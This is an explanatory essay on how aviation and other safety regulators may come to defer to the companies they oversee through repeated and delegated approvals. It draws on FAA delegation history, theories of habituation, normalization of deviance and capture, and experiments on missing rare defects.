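# Regulators' drift toward deference through repeated and delegated approvals

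## What regulators delegate, and the question this raises

Safety regulators decide whether products such as aircraft, ships, buildings and medical devices are safe enough to use. Few do all the checking themselves. Many delegate some of it, which means they formally transfer it to a private body, or to the company seeking approval, while keeping legal responsibility for the result. In the United States, the practice is about as old as aviation regulation. The government has used private people to examine, test and inspect aircraft since at least 1927, according to the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) *Establishment of Organization Designation Authorization Program* (2005).

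Delegation became a public controversy after two Boeing 737 MAX 8 aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Critics accused the FAA of letting Boeing certify its own aircraft. A less familiar possibility is that repeatedly approving a company's work without visible problems leads a regulator to examine it less closely.

### Approval before use

A regulator can check something before or after people start using it. Restaurant inspectors mostly check afterwards, looking for violations in kitchens that are already serving. Aircraft regulators do both, but they put much of their effort into checking beforehand, because no aircraft may legally operate until the FAA has certified it.

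An airliner needs three approvals before it can carry passengers. The *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020) describes all three. It comes from the Special Committee to review the FAA's Aircraft Certification Process, a panel of five experts that the US Transportation Secretary appointed after the crashes. The type certificate approves the design. To get one, the manufacturer must show through analysis, laboratory tests and flight tests that the design meets every applicable rule, and the FAA must find that it does. This usually takes five to eight years. The production certificate approves the factory and its quality system. The airworthiness certificate covers a single aircraft, identified by its serial number, and attests that it matches the approved design and is in a condition to fly safely. Once an aircraft is in service, manufacturers and airlines must report certain defects,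 and the FAA can order repairs.

People who approve things in advance get poor feedback. Holding a design back quickly leads to late deliveries and an unhappy manufacturer, but a design they wrongly approve may fly for years before anyone discovers the mistake.

Regulators also routinely review designs they have seen before. When a manufacturer changes an approved design, it can usually apply for an amended type certificate, and reviewers then concentrate on the changes and whatever the changes affect. The Special Committee counted 43 amendments to the certificate for the Airbus A320 family. Between 2013 and 2017, the FAA's certification service issued 4,173 supplemental type certificates, which approve modifications to existing designs, and 10,340 approvals for makers of parts.

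### Designees, and the unit inside the company

A designee is a private person whom the FAA authorises to make findings on its behalf. Some designees are independent consultants, while others are salaried employees of the manufacturer whose work they approve. An individual designee has an FAA adviser, who watches some of the work, reads the paperwork and rates the designee. Designees may not waive a rule, accept an unproven technology or grant an exemption, and the FAA can end a designation at any time, for any reason.

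In 1956 the agency also began delegating to whole companies. The 2005 rule merged the programmes created since then into one, the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). The company is called the ODA holder, and its ODA unit is a group of at least two people who do the delegated work. They work under an administrator, who must be a full-time employee of the company. Boeing's unit had 1,399 members when the Special Committee reported, with 1,004 in engineering and 395 in manufacturing. On its page *Delegated Organizations*, the FAA writes that ODA holders typically carry out the kinds of FAA functions that they would normally seek from the FAA.

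In a typical delegated finding, company engineers design a system, test it and write up the evidence that it meets a given rule. A unit member, who works for the same company, examines the evidence and decides on the FAA's behalf whether it is good enough. FAA staff may look at that decision, sample it later, or never see it. The FAA chooses at the start of a project which findings to keep for its own staff, and on large projects it often delegates more as the work proceeds, as it did with the 737 MAX.

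A team of FAA engineers and inspectors, the Organization Management Team, oversees each ODA. In 2020 the team carried out a detailed audit every two years, each member did a yearly review in their specialty, and the team looked at each new project to decide what the unit could handle. The FAA replaced that routine in October 2025, when it issued a new version of its *Organization Designation Authorization Procedures* (2025). Under the new order, according to the agency's *Questions and Answers (Q&A)* (2025), checks continue throughout the year within a surveillance window of one to four years. The length of the window depends on the company's performance and the complexity of its authorisation. Larger units and companies with many unresolved corrective actions get more checks. Site visits by the team's engineers, once compulsory, are now optional.

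AIN's *Regulations and Government* (2007) reports that the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, warned that wider use of organisational designees would turn the FAA into a monitor of organisations, one step removed from the people doing the certification work. The GAO also found that FAA offices were sometimes slow to remove designees who performed badly, possibly because staff disliked taking disciplinary action. The FAA has continued to move towards overseeing organisations. *FAA Updates ODA Procedures for Part 135* (2025), from the aviation trade association NATA, quotes the new order's reasoning that managing organisations is more efficient than managing many individuals.

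### Is this self-certification?

Trade journalists have used the term "self-certification" freely. AVweb's *FAA Grants Boeing More Autonomy On Certification* reported the start of Boeing's ODA as an increase in the company's authority to "self-certify". The FAA has rejected the label from the beginning, writing in the 2005 rule that the programme "does not introduce any type of self-certification". The Special Committee made the same denial under a separate heading.

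The argument for the denial is that under real self-certification, a manufacturer's own statement that it had met the rules would be enough, whereas under delegation the manufacturer must show compliance and a second person, authorized by the FAA, must find that it has complied. While making that finding, the designee is legally distinct from the employer. The company may not interfere, and unit members have a legal right to communicate freely with the FAA, as the agency sets out in *N 8100.19*. The FAA also insists that an ODA is "a privilege, not a right" and that it can withdraw one.

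This seems legally correct, but it describes working life less well, because the company controls the unit member's pay and promotion and employs their colleagues. The Special Committee conceded that commercial priorities can still conflict with a unit's safety priorities. Its general defence of delegation also deserves somewhat less weight because it described its approach as collaborative and said that its mandate was not to find fault. The objection dates back to at least 1973, when Representative Jack Brooks told Congress that "it appears the regulated are regulating themselves". The FAA Administrator answered that using private expertise was a practical necessity, and Congress left the system as it was.

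### Delegation, scrutiny and safety are different things

Any one of these three claims can be true while the other two are false: the regulator delegates more tasks, delegated work gets less scrutiny, and safety gets worse. People who argue about delegation often treat them as a single claim.

Scrutiny here means the chance that a review finds an existing defect, whoever does the review. Delegation could therefore raise scrutiny if a designee knows a technology better than the available FAA engineer does. In 2005 the FAA asserted that approvals by delegated organisations were as good as its own. One commenter on the draft rule predicted that checking a company's systems instead of its technical work would eventually reduce safety. The FAA replied that the change would increase safety by freeing its staff for more critical tasks. Counting delegated tasks cannot settle which prediction was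 right.

Scrutiny can also fall where the regulator has delegated nothing. FAA staff themselves check that flight simulators behave like the aircraft they imitate. GAO's *Flight Simulators* (2026) found that the number of simulators grew more than sixfold between 1990 and 2025, while the number of staff in the programme stayed level. That does not prove that evaluators now miss more faults.

It helps to have a separate word for what critics of the FAA usually have in mind. Deference means accepting a company's judgement without an independent check, whether or not the regulator formally delegated the task. An FAA engineer who signs off a test report unread is deferring, though nobody delegated anything. An FAA auditor who reworks a designee's calculation from scratch is not deferring, though the task was the designee's. Deference can enter very early in a project. The Special Committee noted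 that the FAA depends on information from the manufacturer when it decides which parts of a design need its direct attention, and that no regulation obliges the manufacturer to disclose its design assumptions. (In practice, the committee added, the critical ones come out during the review.)

AVweb's *GAO Criticizes FAA Designee Program* reports on a GAO review that found the FAA's monitoring of its 13,400 designees, including doctors and flight examiners, inadequate and inconsistent. But the review identified no systematic safety problem. Defenders of delegation can also point to the air carrier fatality rate, which fell from 80.9 per 100 million passengers in fiscal 1996 to 0.6 in fiscal 2019, while Congress and the FAA expanded delegation.

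That number is a poor guide to how well the FAA reviews designs. With roughly a billion passengers a year, a rate of 0.6 comes to about six deaths, but the two 737 MAX crashes, both in fiscal 2019, killed 346 people. The rate must therefore exclude those crashes, presumably because foreign airlines were flying the planes, even though they are the two accidents most closely tied to an FAA design approval. Safety can also get worse while scrutiny holds steady, for instance if more aircraft go to airlines with weaker pilot training. The FAA has no control over that training when another country's authority is in charge.

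### Why regulators delegate at all

The most obvious reason the FAA delegates is the volume of work. The Special Committee counted about 7,500 designees and about 1,340 staff in the FAA's entire certification service, or between five and six designees per employee. Boeing's unit alone had more members than the service had staff. Unit members can have other duties at the company, so these counts don't measure hours worked, but even allowing for that, 1,340 people could not plausibly absorb the work. The FAA's caseload had been growing for decades before the ODA existed. A 1993 GAO report, which the FAA cited in the 2005 rule, put the increase in certification work at fivefold over fifty years.

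Regulators also delegate to get expertise. The Special Committee argued that engineers who leave industry for the regulator gradually lose touch with the newest technology, while designees work with it every day. Manufacturers want speed, and the FAA acknowledged in 2005 that a company might willingly pay for an ODA because the work gets done faster. Congress also instructed the FAA in 2012 and again in 2018 to delegate more.

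The headcounts alone don't show how much of this delegation is necessary. In *Aircraft Certification “Transformation”* (2019), the FAA's own unions called management's statements about a lack of resources inaccurate and warned against taking FAA engineers out of the critical path of certification. The Transportation Department's Inspector General, in one of its *Audit Reports*, found that the FAA had no comprehensive process for working out how many staff ODA oversight needs. The FAA may well be short of people, but without such a process it cannot say by how many. The number of engineers did fall in fiscal 2025, when the FAA hired 60 and lost 91, according to AVweb's *FAA Calls For More Safety Inspectors, Engineers*.

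### Does a run of approvals lower scrutiny?

Scale, expertise and pressure from Congress can explain why a regulator delegates a great deal, but they do not by themselves explain why it would examine the fiftieth approval less closely than the fifth. The FAA's written policy does point toward less scrutiny as trust grows. One of its orders, which the Special Committee quotes, states that the value of FAA involvement "decreases when appropriate trust and designee capability exists". The 2025 oversight rules similarly require fewer checks of companies that fix their problems promptly.

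A regulator that has closely checked a company's work fifty times and found it sound has good evidence for trusting the company and spending its hours elsewhere. Fifty approvals with no visible harm afterwards may seem like similar evidence, but they are far weaker, because a lax regulator can see almost as little harm as a strict one. In an invented example, a regulator approves 20 designs. One in ten arrives with a dangerous defect, and each defect that reviewers miss has a one-in-twenty chance of causing visible harm in the years that follow. If reviewers catch 90 per cent of defects, the chance of seeing no harm at all is about 99 per cent. If they catch only half, it is still about 95 per cent.

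Does a run of approvals without visible harm in itself lower a regulator's scrutiny? If so, does the cause resemble habituation, in which a response to a repeated stimulus fades for reasons other than fatigue and returns when the stimulus changes? Scrutiny could also decline because of industry influence, too few staff, orders from the legislature or trust that the company has earned.

Theory can show what each of these explanations predicts and how those predictions differ. In experiments, researchers can give people long runs of items to check and count what they miss. Inspection records show whether an inspector who returns to a site finds fewer problems than a newcomer does. Agency records can be used to compare approvals with workload, deadlines, staff turnover and later jobs in industry. The history of the FAA and Boeing covers one regulator and one company through decades of approvals,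 two crashes and the years after. Surveys of FAA engineers and Boeing's designees record what the people doing the checking thought was happening. Evidence from ships, buildings and medical devices can be used to test whether any of this holds outside aviation.

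## Five explanations of growing deference and what each predicts

Scrutiny could fall because of habituation, industry influence, a lack of staff or knowledge, orders from the legislature or earned trust, and these causes call for different remedies. Moving inspectors to a new company every few years should reduce habituation, but it would do harm if scrutiny is falling because nobody at the agency stays long enough to learn the technology.

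### Habituation

Psychologists have fairly precise criteria for habituation. An animal may turn towards a repeated light less and less, but this is not habituation if the cause is muscle fatigue, sensory fatigue or sensory adaptation. *Habituation to pain*, a review of experiments on healthy people, quotes the 2009 definition by Rankin and colleagues, which includes these exclusions.

Thompson and Spencer listed nine characteristics of habituation in 1966. Florida State University's *Characteristics of Habituation* summarises their list for students. Rankin and colleagues revised the list and added a tenth characteristic, and *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness* (Lloyd, Medina and colleagues, 2014) summarises the revised version. The table below translates each characteristic into what it might look like in an agency, treating a company's submission as the stimulus and the reviewers'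 scrutiny as the response.

| Characteristic of habituation | What it might look like in an agency |
|---|---|
| 1. The response falls with repetition, then levels off | Scrutiny drops over the first approvals and settles at a lower level |
| 2. It recovers at least partly if the stimulus stops for a while | Reviews are stricter after a gap in submissions |
| 3. After several rounds of decline and recovery, it declines faster | Each new run of submissions lulls reviewers sooner |
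| 4. More frequent stimulation brings a faster decline, and a faster recovery | Scrutiny fades sooner for a company that submits weekly than for one that submits yearly |
| 5. Weaker stimuli bring a faster decline, and very strong ones may bring none | Scrutiny fades for small amendments but not for radical new designs |
| 6. The effects keep building after the response has stopped falling | The longer the routine has lasted, the longer scrutiny takes to return |
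| 7. The decline is partly specific to the stimulus | A visibly different design gets a fresh look |
| 8. A different stimulus restores the response to the original one | An unrelated disturbance makes reviewers stricter with routine submissions |
| 9. Repeating that other stimulus restores less each time | The third disturbance has less effect than the first |
| 10. Some effects last for hours, days or weeks | Scrutiny is still low when the next project starts |

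An agency could fit most of these predictions without habituation. A sensible regulator that saw a growing record of good work would also relax its scrutiny and then level off (item 1), spend less time on small amendments (item 5) and look harder at an unfamiliar design (item 7). Item 4 could reflect overwork, since frequent submissions keep reviewers busy.

Item 8, which psychologists call dishabituation, is the most useful test. Lloyd and colleagues also faced rival explanations, because an animal that gradually stops working for food may just be full. They point to research in which people ate more while watching television. Television doesn't empty the stomach, so fullness cannot have been the only reason people were losing interest in the food. The equivalent for an agency would be a disturbance that carries no information about the company's work, such as an office move or a redesigned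 form. If reviewers then found more defects in routine submissions, earned trust could not easily explain it. An accident is a poorer test because it also gives reviewers a good reason to look harder.

In their version of item 7, however, Thompson and Spencer stress that habituation spreads to other stimuli. A regulator might therefore respond less to an amended design that resembles its predecessor, even if the amendment is dangerous. *Context-Specific Habituation* (Dissegna, Turatto and Chiandetti, 2021) reviews evidence that animals can habituate to a stimulus in a particular setting, which suggests that an inspector could grow lax at one factory and stay alert at another that makes the same part.

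The analogy calls for caution for two reasons. First, most of the list comes from research on responses that a stimulus triggers directly, whereas checking a test report is a deliberate act. Lloyd and colleagues think the list could in principle also cover voluntary behaviour and its consequences, but applying it to a certification office is a further step. Second, repetition can also strengthen a response, which psychologists call sensitization. An inspector who has learned where a company tends to make mistakes may find more of them on the tenth visit than on the first.

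Institutional habituation is the hypothesis that an agency's scrutiny falls because approvals are repeated without visible harm. It is looser than the psychological concept because it describes the same pattern of decline without specifying how the decline happens. An agency has no nervous system, so any habituation in the psychological sense must be in its staff, and it should disappear when they leave. If the reduced scrutiny is instead written into a rule, such as a smaller sample for familiar companies, then somebody decided on that rule and the psychological definition no longer applies.

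### When the standard moves

The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a related process at NASA. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, because rubber O-rings failed to seal a joint in a booster rocket. Engineers had known for years that hot gas was damaging the O-rings. They added heat-resistant putty as an extra seal, and because the shuttle kept returning, NASA came to regard the problem as an acceptable risk, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*.

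In Vaughan's 1996 book, engineers repeatedly saw a sign of danger, formally recorded it, reviewed the evidence and formally accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. At the next review, they compared the new damage with what they had accepted at the last one. Between 1977 and 1986 the tolerated amount gradually rose, although nobody had decided to lower the standard. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance.

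Unlike habituation, normalization of deviance can occur while reviewers spend as much time as before, so counting their hours would not detect it. NASA's engineers kept examining the O-rings, holding meetings and writing reports about them, but their idea of a normal result changed. A reviewer who sees a flaw and judges it normal misses the defect, as does one who never opens the report.

New staff should help less here, because newcomers who learn the job from past decisions also learn the standard those decisions set. Even a disaster may not correct that standard. In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after a piece of foam struck its wing, and Vaughan's later chapter *System Effects* recounts that investigators found the same process behind both accidents. Many parts showed anomalies on every mission, so neither the eroded O-rings nor the falling foam stood out as a warning. But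 NASA was judging its own vehicle, and a regulator has more distance from what it reviews, so the theory needs separate evidence before anyone applies it to regulators.

### Capture

Regulatory capture means that a regulator serves the interests of the industry it oversees, whether because of incentives, careers, politics or a shared outlook. People have long suspected that regulators become more prone to capture as they age. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US Attorney General, advised a railroad president against trying to abolish the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated railroads. Olney wrote that the older such a commission grew, the more inclined it would be to "take the business and railroad view of things".

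The political scientist Marver Bernstein drew on that letter in 1955 when he described regulatory agencies as passing through a life cycle of gestation, youth, maturity and old age. A young agency has the backing of an angry public and confronts the industry. The public then loses interest, but the industry stays involved, and the ageing agency comes to protect the companies it was supposed to control. Of the classic theories of capture, this one bears most directly on growing deference, because it predicts a decline over time. It attributes that decline to the loss of political support, so it predicts the same decline in an agency that approves very little.

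The most famous theory does not predict that deference will grow over time. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. They use it to get subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products and fix prices. Stigler tested this partly on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking short-haul freight from the railroads. States with short average rail hauls, where trucks were the bigger threat, tended to set stricter limits. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck 14,000 pounds of cargo if it served a single railroad station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railroad.

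Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, note that Stigler's article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", though it has become the standard reference for it. A fiftieth-anniversary essay in ProMarket puts overclaiming first among the article's five core weaknesses. A more basic problem here is that Stigler's theory describes industries that want more regulation, aimed at their rivals, while a manufacturer waiting for an approval mostly wants less.

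Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, call that second case corrosive capture. Companies get rules made weaker, or enforced less, than lawmakers intended or the public interest requires. They observe that most of the recent alarm about capture concerns this kind. It can work through familiar channels such as campaign contributions, pressure from politicians and the prospect of a job in the industry.

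Deference may also grow from regulators' sense of who they are. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, argues that regulators more readily adopt the views of people they see as members of their own group, as higher in status, or as part of their social networks. This can happen without a bribe or even a conscious choice. Kwak cites an experiment in which Swiss officers in training trusted members of their own platoon more than members of others, though the army had assigned the platoons at random. In another experiment, people whom researchers had labelled "stars", supposedly for their trivia quiz scores, received better offers in a bargaining game. Kwak also describes a 2010 visit by staff of the new US consumer finance agency to a large financial institution. An executive introduced himself to a man he took for one of the visitors. The man replied, "No, I'm one of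 you", and explained that he was from the bank's regulator.

Cultural capture and habituation can be hard to tell apart from outside, since both grow with time spent on one company and both should ease when a newcomer takes over. Their predictions differ for a reviewer who handles hundreds of a company's files from a distant office, because that reviewer can habituate to the files but has little chance to befriend the company's staff.

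Carpenter and Moss set a high standard for calling any of this capture. A critic must offer a falsifiable model of the public interest and show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest. The critic must also show that the industry deliberately acted to bring about the shift and plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. By this standard, an FAA engineer who goes easy on a friend at Boeing has not been captured unless Boeing set out to produce that result. Carpenter and Moss think the Civil Aeronautics Board, which Stigler noted had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938, comes closest of any American case. But even that case falls short, because they find proof of the industry's role elusive.

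They accept that their standard will miss some real cases, because they think false diagnoses are the more common error. Kwak concedes that in most cases nobody will be able to prove that cultural capture decided the outcome. The standard seems right for accusing a particular agency but too strict for choosing between explanations. For that, it is more practical to ask what capture predicts and check whether the records show it.

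### Too few people, or too little knowledge

Regulators may also defer because they lack the capacity to do otherwise. In the simple version of this capacity gap, an agency has more work than its staff can do, and a larger budget would solve the problem. But the sociologist John Downer (2009) argues in *Watching the Watchmaker* that even with unlimited resources, the FAA could not properly judge a new airliner, because its staff lack the close, practical knowledge that comes from building one.

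Downer's best illustration is a simple-sounding test of just one of an aircraft's many systems. To find out whether a jet engine can survive a collision with birds, testers run it at high speed and fire birds into it from a cannon. The bird has to hit the engine where it is most vulnerable, so somebody must decide where that is. In most modern engines it is the front edge of the fan blade, but a heavier or faster bird can shift the greatest stress to the blade's root. The speed is also disputed. The FAA specifies 200 knots, about the speed of take-off and landing, but critics wanted 250, the legal limit at low altitude. The FAA replied that a faster bird could make the test easier, because at 200 knots the blade is likely to absorb a larger slice of the bird at the worst angle. The pilots' association doubted that anyone had proved this.

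If the rules can't settle such questions, somebody has to use judgement, and the people with the best judgement work for the manufacturer. Downer concludes that the FAA in practice evaluates those people, finding out who is competent, who is honest, and whose doubts other engineers take seriously. Downer calls this second-order regulation and finds it elsewhere too. An oil industry regulator said in an interview that "you learn to trust a contractor, and thereafter trust them to do it".

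The figures Downer collects fit the argument quite well. Between 1980 and 1992 the number of designees under the FAA's two main certification branches rose by 330 per cent, while certification staff rose by 31 per cent. That alone could be a simple shortage of people. More telling is an internal FAA review from 1989 of the Boeing 747-400, which had a highly advanced flight management system. The branches responsible for its advanced computer systems had delegated an estimated 75 to 95 per cent of test plans, because FAA staff did not know the system well enough to contribute. Delegation was lowest in older fields such as aircraft structures. If familiarity were the main thing that made the FAA step back, the pattern should have run the other way. (These are figures for delegation, of course. They leave open how carefully the designees looked.)

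Downer may overstate the argument a little, since an engineer who could not design a flight computer can still notice that nobody has tested what happens when a sensor fails. But if Downer is right about the limits of regulators' knowledge, they will also have trouble learning whom to trust. Health inspectors can't visit every burger restaurant, Downer notes, but they can inspect a sample themselves and estimate how well the rest are likely to be complying. The FAA can't do the same with the newest systems, because it has to assess the people who evaluate them without being able to repeat much of their work.

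### Orders from the legislature

An agency may defer because the law requires it to. Carpenter and Moss note that legislatures can fix some outcomes in the statute itself, and some political scientists argue that lawmakers also use an agency's procedures to steer its later decisions. Congress's instructions to the FAA to delegate more are a likely example. This explanation doesn't require anyone at the agency to have become complacent or too friendly with industry. It can also be used to defend deference, since elected representatives are entitled to trade some scrutiny for speed, and officials who refused would be putting their own preferences above the law.

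If a legal mandate caused the deference, scrutiny should change around the date the law takes effect, and for every company the law covers, including those with poor records. A mandate would not explain a slow decline in scrutiny that began years earlier.

The industry may have lobbied for the law, in which case the mandate itself may reflect capture of the legislature. Carpenter and Moss allow for this, though they think deregulation by elected bodies is less likely to meet their definition of capture than deregulation that an agency starts itself. Agencies also keep considerable discretion and can do less than a law seems to call for. Kwak gives the example of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, which declined to examine nonbank mortgage lenders for consumer protection, although a 1994 law had defined its scope by the type of mortgage, regardless of the lender. The text of a statute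 can therefore show what an agency had to delegate, but rarely how closely its staff had to review the rest.

### Earned trust, and the record behind it

The most favourable explanation is that the company's record justifies less checking. Trust frees reviewers' time and can also bring in information. *The role of trust in the regulation of complex and high-risk industries* (Reiss and Mills, 2017) argues that regulators who work with companies depend on a free flow of information, and that trust matters even more where companies may know much more than the regulator. Its case is the FAA's voluntary disclosure programmes, under which companies report their own violations. Companies would probably soon submit fewer reports if the regulator treated each one with suspicion.

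Aircraft manufacturers also have their own strong reasons to build safe aircraft. Downer recounts that after the DC-10 airliner had a string of well-publicised accidents in the 1970s and 1980s, the airline TWA took out full-page advertisements to stress that it owned none. Other airlines cancelled their options to buy the plane, few bought its successor, and the manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, eventually had to merge with Boeing. But Downer also says that a manufacturer whose survival depends on a new design faces other pressures, and that certification would be unnecessary if its interests fully matched the public's.

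Earned trust rests on the company's record, which depends partly on how closely the regulator has been checking. Suppose a company sends in 200 submissions a year and 10 of them contain a defect. With scrutiny at 0.8, reviewers find about 8 of the defects and miss 2. If scrutiny then falls to 0.4 and the next 200 submissions are just as bad, reviewers find about 4 and miss 6. The recorded defect rate has halved, from 4 per cent to 2, while the number of missed defects has tripled.

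A company that had really improved could produce the same record. With a true defect rate of 2.5 per cent and scrutiny still at 0.8, reviewers would find 200 × 0.025 × 0.8 = 4 defects. The agency observes only the product of the company's defect rate and its own scrutiny, so it can't tell which of the two has changed. If officials take the lower figure for better quality, they may delegate more and shorten their reviews. If the defect rate is actually 5 per cent and scrutiny then drops to 0.2, reviewers will find 2 defects, and the company will appear to have improved further.

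An agency can avoid this problem by measuring its scrutiny directly. It could plant known defects in submissions, or have a second team recheck a random sample of what the first team approved. The sample must be large, because a small one can easily miss the defects. With scrutiny at 0.4, reviewers approve 196 of the 200 submissions, 6 of them defective. A second team that rechecked 50 of those 196 without error would still find none of the 6 about 17 per cent of the time.

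A short run of approvals without a failure in service also sets only a loose limit on how often a company's designs fail. Suppose regulators have approved 13 of a company's designs and none has failed. If each design independently has a probability p of failing, the chance of 13 successes in a row is (1 − p)^13, which is 5 per cent when p is about 0.21. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 21 per cent. Lowering that bound to 1 per cent would take 299 approvals without a failure, far more new types than any airliner manufacturer has designed.

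Even this assumes that every bad design eventually fails in public. If only half of them do, the upper bound on the share of bad designs doubles to about 41 per cent. If only one in twenty does, 13 approvals without a public failure rule out nothing. A regulator has other evidence, including test results and its knowledge of the company's engineers, and may reasonably put the risk far below 21 per cent. But then its confidence comes from that other evidence, and the run of approvals has added little.

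### Telling the explanations apart

These causes can operate together, and one can look like another. An understaffed agency checks less and so finds fewer problems, and a few years later it can point to a clean record to justify checking less. An average decline in scrutiny is therefore compatible with nearly all of these explanations, and moments when something changes are more useful for distinguishing them.

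Replacing an inspector can help distinguish habituation from a lack of knowledge, because a newcomer should find more problems if the previous inspector was habituated and fewer if the difficulty is a lack of knowledge. Cultural capture also predicts that a newcomer will find more, so the finding that new inspectors report more violations fits both it and habituation. Novel designs should make a habituated reviewer more attentive, but they should make an agency that lacks expertise more dependent on the company. After an accident, a regulator acting on earned trust should concentrate its extra scrutiny on the company involved and on similar designs until it has new evidence. A habituated regulator should also scrutinize unrelated routine work more closely, but only temporarily.

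The table gives the change in scrutiny that each explanation predicts, all else equal. Normalization of deviance has its own row because its predictions differ from habituation's.

| Explanation | An inspector is replaced | Workload rises | A design is novel | An accident occurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habituation | Rises, then fades again | Fades faster if each reviewer sees more of the same | Rises if the design looks different | Rises even for unrelated routine work, then fades; later accidents have less effect |
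| Normalization of deviance | Little change if the newcomer learns from past decisions | Little direct change | Rises only where no past decision seems to apply | Rises for the part that failed; tolerance can still grow elsewhere |
| Capture | Rises if the newcomer has no ties to the industry; no change if the pressure comes from above | Little direct change | No rise, and perhaps a fall if the company has a lot at stake | Rises while the public is watching, then falls as the industry pushes back |
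| Capacity gap | Falls until the newcomer has learned the technology | Falls, for good and bad companies alike | Falls, most of all for the newest technology | Little lasting change without more staff or expertise |
| Legislative mandate | No change | Little change, unless the law sets deadlines | Depends on what the law covers | Little lasting change until the legislature amends the law |
| Earned trust | Little change if the newcomer knows the company's record | Falls most for companies with good records | Rises, because the record says less about the new design | Rises for the company involved and for similar designs, until new evidence justifies a change |

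## Experiments on people who check and approve repeatedly

Experimenters plant the defects themselves, so they know how many the checkers missed, which an agency rarely knows about its own reviewers. They can also vary one thing at a time, such as how rare the defects are or who pays the checker, and see how scrutiny changes.

### Rare defects

The best-supported finding is that people are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it is rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers search cluttered images in a simulation of airport baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the targets when half the images contained one. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, a 2025 paper on possible remedies, they missed 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did.

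Suppose a company improved by the same factor, so that 1,000 submissions contained 10 defects instead of 500. At those miss rates, reviewers would let through 3 defects instead of 35. The public would be much safer, but the reviewers would catch a smaller share of the defects.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. They tested whether rare targets make people worse at telling a target from clutter, or make them demand more evidence before reporting one. Rarity had no reliable effect on the ability to tell them apart, but it raised the amount of evidence people demanded by about 1.8 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14).

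Demanding more evidence when targets are rare can be reasonable. Someone who only wants to maximize correct answers should report a target whenever the evidence makes one more likely than not. If half the images contain a target, any evidence in favour is enough. If one in a hundred does, the evidence must be more than 99 times as likely to appear in an image with a target as in one without. But maximizing correct answers is a bad policy when a miss does far more harm than a false alarm, as it does with bombs and aircraft.

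The effect also differs from habituation because it depends on the share of items that are defective, not on how many someone has already checked. A reviewer who knew on the first day that nearly everything was sound would have the same reason to demand strong evidence before calling an item defective. If this happens in agencies, the drift toward deference looks more like an unwise response to earned trust than like numbness.

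The direction of the shift is hard to doubt, but its true size is probably smaller than 1.8 standard deviations. Small studies reported larger shifts than big ones, which can happen when striking results are easier to publish, and Caruso and colleagues could use fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons.

Experience doesn't seem to protect people much. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between novices and professionals (radiologists or airport screeners). Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe ran the most realistic test, reported in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013). Over nine months they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary work of a hospital's breast screening service, gradually enough that cancer stayed rare. The radiologists missed 30 per cent of the cancers. When six radiologists later read only those 100 cases,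 half of which had cancer, they missed 12 per cent.

People may be even more likely to miss items that are extremely rare. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game in which players spotted 92 per cent of the illegal items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time.

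### Does the checker find out?

The effect depends heavily on feedback. Caruso and colleagues found a considerably larger shift when people were told after every image whether they had been right. When targets are rare, that feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing there. In recent experiments on spotting road hazards and cancerous blood cells, the shift appeared only when people got feedback.

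Without feedback, the effect can reverse. Levari and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, asked people to sort cases one at a time and then made one category rarer. People widened that category in response. In one experiment they judged research proposals, and as clearly unethical proposals became less common, they started rejecting ambiguous ones that they would have approved earlier. This is some evidence against the hypothesis of institutional habituation, because a long run of mostly acceptable cases made people stricter.

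Officials seldom learn promptly whether an approval was right, so their situation is closer to that in the experiments without feedback, where laxity was weak or absent. But if staff take each uneventful year as confirmation that the previous year's approvals were right, they in effect give themselves the feedback that makes people lax. The experiments can't show how officials interpret uneventful years.

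Researchers have had a hard time removing the effect, which *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) calls particularly stubborn. In an earlier series of seven experiments, Wolfe and colleagues tried several methods, including slowing people down and having two people search together. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that detection increased only when they interrupted the routine with bursts of frequent targets and gave feedback during the bursts alone. This method also produced more false alarms. An agency could imitate it with training sessions full of defective submissions, though it would have to accept some extra delay for sound ones.

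### Repeated warnings

Studies of computer security warnings come closer to testing repetition itself, because the same box appears again and again and people who dismiss it usually come to no harm. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) scanned people's brains and tracked their eyes while showing them warnings over a five-day working week. Attention fell with repetition, partly recovered between days, and fell less when the warnings kept changing their appearance, all of which are recognised signs of habituation.

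The same researchers then ran a three-week field experiment with people installing apps on their phones. Before each installation, participants saw a warning that listed what the app would be allowed to do. They heeded the warnings less as the weeks passed, but the decline was much smaller among those whose warnings varied in appearance.

Installing an app despite a warning is a small act of approval, so this is the clearest experimental sign that something like habituation can affect approvals. But the task is easier than a regulator's in one important way, because somebody else has already found the danger and the user only has to heed the warning. A certification engineer has to find the problem in a long submission that may not mention it. An agency's closest equivalent to the app warning is probably a standard caveat that appears in every test report and that reviewers stop reading.

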